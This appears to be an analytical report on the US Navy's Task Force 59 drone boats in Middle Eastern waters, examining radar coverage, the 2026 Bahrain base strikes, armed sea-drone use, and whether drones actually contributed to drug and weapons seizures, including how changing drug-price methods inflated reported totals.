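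The patrol area was 219,000 square kilometers, about half the Red Sea. CMF called the watch "constant", which is true of the boats but not of most of the water. Suppose each boat's radar could detect vessels out to 20 kilometers in every direction and that the four circles never overlapped. The boats would then have seen

4 × π × 20² ≈ 5,000 square kilometers,

or about 2.3 percent of the area at any moment. The 20-kilometer range is an assumption, and a generous one for a low wooden skiff seen from a small boat's antenna. If the range were 10 kilometers, the share would fall to about 0.6 percent.

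Four boats can be far more useful than that percentage implies if they are placed well. Lined up 40 kilometers apart, they would form a barrier 160 kilometers long. That would leave large gaps at the Red Sea's widest point, which is about 350 kilometers across, but in a narrower stretch the boats could detect most of the traffic heading north or south. A dhow crossing the middle of a boat's circle at 8 knots would stay in radar range for about 2.7 hours, long enough for an operator to notice it and point a camera. CMF has not published where it put the boats.

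A moving boat can search new water, but only slowly. At 3 knots it covers 133 kilometers a day, and its radar sweeps a strip 40 kilometers wide. Four boats on separate routes would sweep the whole area in about ten days, or about five times in 50 days. That is enough to map fishing grounds and regular shipping routes, but much less useful for catching a particular dhow, which could cross the sea in a day while the nearest boat was 100 kilometers away.

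Persistent surveillance improves the odds of spotting crews that repeat a route. If each trip had a 10 percent chance of passing within a boat's range, a crew making ten trips would have a 65 percent chance of being seen at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the trips were independent. Operators would also have to recognize which dhows were worth boarding, and 50 days of records on the local pattern of life would help them do so.

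According to Seck, Echeverria said in January 2025 that attempts to steal American USVs had increased after Hamas's October 2023 attacks on Israel, but that the Navy had kept all the vessels. Two months later he declined to say whether the attempts in the Red Sea were continuing.

McKee said the extra surveillance helped his staff know "where to put warships in the right place". CMF's account of the patrol includes no example of a ship that moved because of a USV's report, and no count of suspicious vessels.

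### The strikes on the Bahrain base

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck the Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain the same day. Just before the war, the Navy had cut staff at the headquarters there to fewer than 100, according to Fox News' *US Navy reduces staff to 'mission critical' levels in Bahrain*. Hours after the first strikes, NAVCENT told personnel living around the base that the area was no longer safe and that it would pay for hotels elsewhere, according to a leaked email cited in Defense One's *Iranian drones damage US Navy base in Bahrain; Americans evacuate* (2026).

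A Wall Street Journal analysis of satellite images, social media footage and interviews, published in June, found damage to command centers and at least 12 other buildings, according to Ynet's *After Iran strikes, US rethinks Gulf bases and weighs Israel* (2026). One official told the newspaper that the Fifth Fleet headquarters was no longer usable. Repairs to all the sites would cost about $386 million, including about $200 million for the headquarters, not counting equipment inside the buildings. In Defense News' *The devastation of NSA Bahrain is a national security warning* (2026), a retired captain writes that communications towers were also damaged and that much of the staff appears to have moved.

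No public source says whether the strikes hit the Robotics Operations Center or whether the Navy moved it. The Journal's list of damaged buildings, as reported by Ynet, does not identify any as Task Force 59's. A June 2026 Fifth Fleet announcement on NAVCENT's website suggests a wider move, because its dateline is Tampa, home of US Central Command, instead of the usual Manama. But a dateline mostly shows where the press officers are. That same month, a Reuters article, *Five facts on sea drones after U.S. helicopter rescue* (Stone, 2026), still described the unit as based in Bahrain, though it may have been repeating older background.

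The unit could evidently still run boats, because one carried out a rescue in June. Software that lets a sailor steer by clicking on a map doesn't need a particular building, as long as the satellite links work. The work of launching, repairing and refueling boats is harder to move, and a 24-foot drone boat could not reach the Navy's new main supply hub and return on one tank of fuel. After the strikes the Navy shifted that hub to Diego Garcia, an island about 2,200 miles from its carriers in the Gulf of Oman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Navy carrier’s problems are tied to attacks on U.S. base*.

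It is also unclear whether Task Force 59's counter-smuggling patrols continued. Hawkins said that the strikes on the base did not significantly affect operations, but he was speaking about Central Command as a whole and did not mention smuggling. The Navy kept up some surveillance during the war with GARC speedboats, but they may not have been looking for drugs or weapons. No public source reports that the smuggling patrols stopped.

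### The Corsair rescue

At 3:33 a.m. local time on 9 June 2026, a US Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman. President Trump said Iran had shot it down. A Corsair drone boat operated by Task Force 59 found the two crew members, who climbed aboard. A US official told ABC News that the boat carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. Central Command said the rescue took about two hours, according to ABC7's *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026), and officials described it as the first of its kind.

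A Corsair can do 35 knots, so even if it left at once and traveled for the full two hours, it started within 70 nautical miles of the crew. Finding two people in the water, mostly in the dark, is impressive for a boat with no one aboard, but the official did not say how it located them. If the crew had radioed their position or carried a beacon, the Corsair's operators would have known where to look.

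### From surveillance to attack

Task Force 59 had started work on weapons well before the war. On 23 October 2023, during the Digital Talon exercise, drones helped find a target boat in international waters, and a Devil Ray fired small missiles at it. The missiles hit every time, according to NAVCENT's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023). A person in the Robotics Operations Center made each decision to fire, so staff could now order an attack from the same room that received surveillance video. Cooper said the exercise took the unit "beyond just maritime domain awareness", its traditional focus.

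It remained an exercise for some time. In January 2024, while the Houthis were attacking merchant ships, a Fifth Fleet spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2024) that Task Force 59 had no part in defending Red Sea shipping or in operations against Houthi positions.

On 16 December 2025, Task Force 59 launched a LUCAS attack drone from the USS *Santa Barbara*. LUCAS drones fly into their targets and explode. This one belonged to Task Force Scorpion Strike, an attack squadron that US special operations forces had set up. According to Seapower Magazine, it was the first launch of an aerial attack drone from a US Navy warship.

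In July 2026, three Corsair sea drones struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). Central Command called it the first American use of sea drones in combat. It is less clear who controlled the boats. AGSI's analysis groups the strike with Task Force 59's work, while Central Command's announcement in Seapower Magazine credits Scorpion Strike.

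Either way, each Corsair used in a strike leaves one fewer to watch for dhows. Iranian crews also have no obvious way to tell an armed Corsair from one on patrol, which gives them a reason to shoot at both. In 2022, by contrast, they towed the Explorers or lifted them out of the water, then gave them back.

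## What the drones are credited with in drug and weapons seizures

No official has publicly identified a drug or weapons seizure in the Fifth Fleet's waters in which a Task Force 59 drone or its software found, tracked or flagged the smugglers' boat. The argument that the drones helped rests mainly on Cooper's statement that total seizures rose sharply after the unit began work.

A missile seizure in the Gulf of Oman comes closest to a named case of a seizure credited to a drone. In the dark on 23 February 2023, an unmanned American surveillance plane detected a small boat heading south from Iran at high speed, according to the British account carried by Marine Link. The frigate HMS *Lancaster* sent its Wildcat helicopter after the boat, whose crew ignored radio calls to stop and turned toward Iran, according to the Royal Navy's *HMS Lancaster seizes anti-tank missiles after high-speed chase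 in Gulf of Oman* (2023). Royal Marines boarded the boat and found anti-tank missiles and parts for medium-range ballistic missiles. Binnie (2023) reported for Janes that nobody had found ballistic missile parts in an Iranian weapons shipment before.

A drone probably did lead to this seizure, but it was an aerial one, and NAVCENT's *U.S. Forces Assist UK Seizure of Missiles Shipped from Iran* (2023) credits American "airborne" surveillance, not Task Force 59. The fleet had flown drones for years before the task force existed. It is also unclear whether a tip had sent the drone to that stretch of sea.

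### What officials credited

Officials mostly credited the other large seizures to ships and crews. The Navy made three weapons seizures in the Gulf of Oman between November 2022 and January 2023, and the last boat was on a route that smugglers had used before to supply the Houthis, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Seizes More Than 2,000 AK-47's from Fishing Vessel*. The fleet would know to search a route like that even without drones. In the December case, sailors found more than a million rounds of ammunition during a "flag verification boarding", or check on a vessel's nationality, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Seizes 1.1 Million Rounds of Ammunition, Other Illegal Weapons* (2022). The check gave the sailors legal grounds to go aboard, but it doesn't explain why they picked that boat.

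Officials also credited crews and partner forces in the drug cases. In NAVCENT's *U.S. Naval Forces in Middle East Interdict $29 Million in Illegal Drugs* (2022), the captain of the cutter *Charles Moulthrope* called his crew's seizure "a team effort". A French captain praised CMF's ships and member nations in NAVCENT's *Combined Maritime Forces, U.S. Coast Guard Make $21 Million Drug Seizure* (2023). A Marine general praised the cooperation between Coast Guardsmen, Marines and sailors in NAVCENT's *Task Force 51/5-Led Operation Leads to Seizure of Narcotics At Sea* (2024). Combined Maritime Forces (2026) credited the Pakistan Navy with a record methamphetamine seizure in October 2025.

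Capt. Dave Barr of the New Zealand navy, then deputy commander of CTF 150, came closest to discussing how ships choose which boats to board. In NAVCENT's *CMF's Combined Task Force 150 and U.S. Coast Guard Integration* (2025), he said it was important to "accurately identify those vessels that are likely to be carrying narcotics" because the area was full of lawful fishing and trading boats, but he did not say how his staff did this.

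Accounts of two drug seizures by HMS *Lancaster* in 2025 mention drones, but these were the frigate's own. In May, the *Lancaster* secretly followed a suspicious dhow in the Arabian Sea for more than 24 hours. The frigate's crew launched a Peregrine, a small unmanned helicopter that can fly for hours and send live information to the ship's operations room. The captain said the ship had relied on "her own organic assets", meaning the aircraft and people it carried, according to The Maritime Executive's *Task Force Makes Another Drug Burst in the Arabian Sea* (2025). The crew had first used a Peregrine in a drug seizure that March. Both cases show that drones can help a ship watch a suspect, but they are not evidence for Task Force 59's network.

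Aerial drones were also used in anti-smuggling work before Task Force 59's first Saildrone left Aqaba. CTF 150 made eight drug seizures in November 2021, and its commander listed unmanned aircraft among the contributors in Combined Maritime Forces' *CTF 150 Seizes Record Amount of Illegal Drugs in 2021* (2021), along with ships, helicopters and planes.

| Date | Ship or force | Main cargo | Credited in the announcement or report | Source |
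| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 Sep 2022 | USCGC *Charles Moulthrope* | 2,410 kg heroin | The crew and CTF 150's staff | Seapower |
| Early Oct 2022 | HMS *Montrose* | 870 kg methamphetamine | The boarding team and ship's company | Seapower |
| 10 Oct 2022 | USCGC *Glen Harris* | 5,000 kg hashish, 800 kg methamphetamine | The cutter, on patrol | Seapower |
| 12 Oct 2022 | USCGC *Charles Moulthrope* | 2,980 kg opium, 400 kg methamphetamine | The crew | NAVCENT |
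| 8 Nov 2022 | USS *The Sullivans* and two smaller ships | Over 70 tons of a rocket-fuel ingredient, 100 tons of urea | The three ships | gCaptain |
| 1 Dec 2022 | USS *Lewis B. Puller* | Over 1 million rounds of ammunition | Sailors making a flag check | NAVCENT |
| 6 Jan 2023 | USS *Chinook*, with two other ships | 2,116 AK-47 rifles | The boarding team and supporting ships | gCaptain |
| 23 Feb 2023 | HMS *Lancaster* | Anti-tank missiles, ballistic missile parts | A US unmanned plane and the ship's helicopter | Marine Link |
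| 14 Nov 2023 | USCGC *Emlen Tunnell* | 2,000 kg hashish, 384 kg methamphetamine | CMF's ships and member nations | NAVCENT |
| Late 2024 | USCGC *Glen Harris* | 5,316 kg hashish, 181 kg heroin | Coast Guardsmen, Marines and sailors | NAVCENT |
| 19 Mar 2025 | USCGC *Emlen Tunnell* | 200 kg methamphetamine, 60 kg heroin | The crew and CTF 150's staff | NAVCENT |
| May 2025 | HMS *Lancaster* | 1 ton heroin, 660 kg hashish | The ship's own drone, helicopter, intelligence team and marines | The Maritime Executive |
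| 18 Oct 2025 | Pakistan Navy | Over 2 tons methamphetamine, 50 kg cocaine | The Pakistan Navy, under Saudi-led CTF 150 | Combined Maritime Forces |

The lack of a named case is some evidence that clear successes were rare. Task Force 59 had good reason to publicize a success, because it was trying to persuade partners to buy boats. The Navy also mentioned the surveillance plane's help in 2023, so it doesn't always keep such help secret. Secret successes are still possible, because the Navy might leave drones out of its announcements to keep smugglers from learning how it found one boat and avoiding the same mistake.

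### Cooper's totals

In late 2022, Cooper said that seizures were worth about $100 million in 2021 and had already reached $750 million in 2022. AFCEA's *Drones Catch Pirates—and Smugglers* links the rise to the arrival of USVs and to a tip line that pays rewards. The fleet had set up the rewards program that summer, and callers made more than 300 reports in 90 days.

The tip line makes it hard to know how much the USVs added to the seizures. A caller who names a dhow and its sailing date could be more useful than weeks of radar coverage, but Cooper did not say how many of the 300 reports led to a boarding. More patrols, better intelligence or more smuggling could also have raised the totals. If traffickers shipped twice as much and the fleet caught the same share, seizures would double without any improvement in surveillance.

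The increase also began too early for the drones to explain all of it. The US and its partners seized $51.5 million worth of drugs in 2020, and their highest annual total since at least 2015 had been $70 million, in 2018, according to Navy Times' *Weapon, illicit drug seizures in US 5th Fleet skyrocketed in 2021* (2022). In 2021 they seized $193 million worth, more than in the previous four years combined. CTF 150 had seized $189 million of that by 9 December, three days before the first Explorer left Aqaba.

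At the time, however, Cooper credited "presence and vigilance", and Hawkins told Navy Times that the fleet had increased its patrols. Cooper's later figure of $100 million for 2021 is also hard to reconcile with the $193 million that NAVCENT (2022) had published. The New Zealand Defence Force, whose navy led CTF 150 that December, put the 2021 total at $229 million. An increase from $193 million to $750 million is a little less than fourfold, while Cooper's figures imply a sevenfold rise.

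The weapons total has the same problem. Navy ships seized about 8,700 illicit weapons in 2021, but the U.S. Navy's count includes thousands of rifles the USS *Winston S. Churchill* found off Somalia in February and thousands more the USS *Monterey* found in May. Task Force 59 did not exist until September. The only weapons seizure NAVCENT lists after mid-July yielded 1,400 rifles, about 16 percent of the year's total.

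NAVCENT also reported that more than 50 boardings between mid-July and the end of 2021 led to 15 seizures, a success rate of almost 30 percent when Task Force 59 had barely started. Crews were evidently not picking dhows at random. If drones and software later improved the choice of targets, the success rate should have risen, all else being equal. The later announcements give amounts seized but not the number of searches that found nothing, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the rate rose.

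The software was also not ready to do much of the choosing in 2022. In October 2023, Corridan told Nextgov that his team was still trying to get its AI to pick out items of concern from the drones' sensors and alert a sailor. He described the unit as still in a "very reactive state". Automatic alerts therefore probably explain little of the 2022 increase, though sailors watching the video could have noticed suspicious boats themselves. AFCEA, however, reported that AI was already tracking suspicious movements and that CMF had deployed "hundreds" of USVs. The Navy counted only about 50 in the region almost a year later.

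### What a kilogram was worth

The dollar totals also exaggerate the rise because the Navy changed how it priced drugs. NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Ships Interdict Heroin Worth $4 Million with International Task Force* (2021) values 385 kg of heroin at about $4 million, or $10,400 a kilogram. Nine months later, NAVCENT valued the *Charles Moulthrope*'s 2,410 kg at $85 million, or about $35,300 a kilogram.

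The 2021 total used regional wholesale prices. By the end of 2022, the U.S. Navy was reporting "U.S. street value" instead, which is usually much higher because it includes every markup between the importer and the user. The September 2022 announcement doesn't specify which price it used, but a switch to street value would explain most of the difference.

It is possible to estimate what the 2021 drugs would have been worth at the newer prices. The *Montrose*'s haul implies about $51,700 for a kilogram of methamphetamine. Subtracting methamphetamine at that price from the *Glen Harris*'s $48 million haul leaves about $1,300 for a kilogram of hashish. Applied to the weights CTF 150 had reported by early December 2021, these prices give

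- heroin: 6,550 kg × $35,300 ≈ $231 million
- methamphetamine: 4,052 kg × $51,700 ≈ $209 million
- hashish: 56,834 kg × $1,300 ≈ $74 million

The total is about $515 million, so the rise to $750 million would be about 45 percent instead of sevenfold. This is a rough estimate based on the prices of three hauls. The true rise was probably larger, since Cooper's figure didn't cover all of 2022 and the Navy may have valued some of that year's earlier hauls at the old prices. But the prices used here give about $32 million for a January 2023 haul, close to the $33 million reported in NAVCENT's *U.S., International Forces Seize Illegal Drugs in Gulf of Oman* (2023).

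Later totals have the same problem. Seapower (2023) carried a Navy statement that seizures in 2021 and 2022 were worth more than $1 billion, a sum that apparently adds wholesale values to street values.

The prices used to value seizures also changed. In late 2024 the *Glen Harris* seized 181 kg of heroin and more than five tons of hashish, which NAVCENT valued at $4.6 million in total. At the September 2022 price, the heroin alone would have been worth $6.4 million. A year later, Combined Maritime Forces (CMF) valued the Pakistan Navy's haul at $157 million, or roughly $75,000 a kilogram. That is well above the 2022 price for methamphetamine, even though CMF describes it as a wholesale value. In the same announcement, CMF valued seizures for the last quarter of 2025 at more than $333.5 million, but the amounts it listed add up to about $429 million.

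Weight is a better measure if each drug is weighed separately. In fiscal 2024, CTF 150 seized three times as much methamphetamine as in 2021, but 44 percent less heroin and 62 percent less hashish. Cameras can't show what is in a hold, so better surveillance would probably have moved all three amounts in the same direction. The differences seem more likely to come from changes in what traffickers were shipping.

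### Freed ships and frightened smugglers

The Navy also argues that drones can help even when they don't find smugglers. Hawkins told The War Zone in January 2023 that they had a deterrent effect, and Corridan said the aim was to use crewed ships more efficiently. For example, if an Explorer watches a quiet stretch of the Gulf, a cutter can patrol the Gulf of Oman instead. If the cutter then seized heroin there, the drone would deserve some credit, although it was hundreds of miles away and no announcement would mention it.

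This is a fair point, and the Navy could check it by counting how many more days its ships spent on smuggling patrols because of drones. It hasn't published such a count, which would also have to include the time ships spend looking after drones. In April 2023, two Coast Guard cutters escorted an Arabian Fox drone boat through the Strait of Hormuz while Iranian forces watched, according to Fox Business' *US Navy to use unmanned, AI-driven ships to counter smuggling, illegal fishing*. One of them, the *Charles Moulthrope*, had seized the $85 million of heroin seven months earlier.

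Bryan Clark, the Hudson Institute analyst, told Nextgov that the drones' constant surveillance had "made a difference" by scaring off traffickers and illegal fishermen. But deterrence should make seizures fall, while better detection should make them rise, so almost any trend in the totals could be interpreted as success. A more convincing test would compare smuggling in areas the drones did and didn't watch. CMF's account of its 2025 Red Sea patrol with Task Force 59's boats doesn't include this comparison.

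### The Caribbean seizure

The clearest public case of a drone boat helping to catch smugglers comes from the Fourth Fleet, which covers the waters around Central and South America. In April 2023, Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro announced that the fleet would adopt Task Force 59's methods. He called the region the "best suited" place to put the unit's ideas into operation, Fox Business reported. Clark would have preferred that the Navy go straight to the Pacific, where he expected it to need drones more for targeting than for surveillance.

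On 16 October 2025, one of the Fourth Fleet's long-endurance USVs detected a vessel that Joint Interagency Task Force South, a US-led organization that tracks drug traffickers, had already designated as a target. The USV followed the vessel until a Navy ship could intercept it, and the ship's crew seized cocaine worth $81 million, according to Williams (2026) in *Navy's unmanned vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean*.

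The software's part is less clear. Williams writes that the USV "detected and identified" the target, but quotes the fleet's commander, Rear Adm. Carlos Sardiello, as saying that the team on the watch floor identified it. Perhaps the USV sent a picture and a sailor recognized the target. Sardiello also said the seizure followed months of refining tactics.

The boat's maker, Saildrone (2026), says the boat was a Voyager and "directly enabled" the seizure. UK Defence Journal's *Saildrone USV credited in 81m cocaine interdiction* pointed out that Saildrone made this claim in August 2026 while announcing a $16.3 million Navy order to keep its boats in the region. The company had an obvious interest in the story, but the Navy had published the main facts two months earlier.

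Saildrone has sent the same model, the Voyager, to the Fifth Fleet's waters, so Task Force 59 has had boats that could do this job. Whether they could do it as well there depends partly on the target. To find one wooden dhow among hundreds of similar ones, a Voyager would need a good description of it or a recent position.
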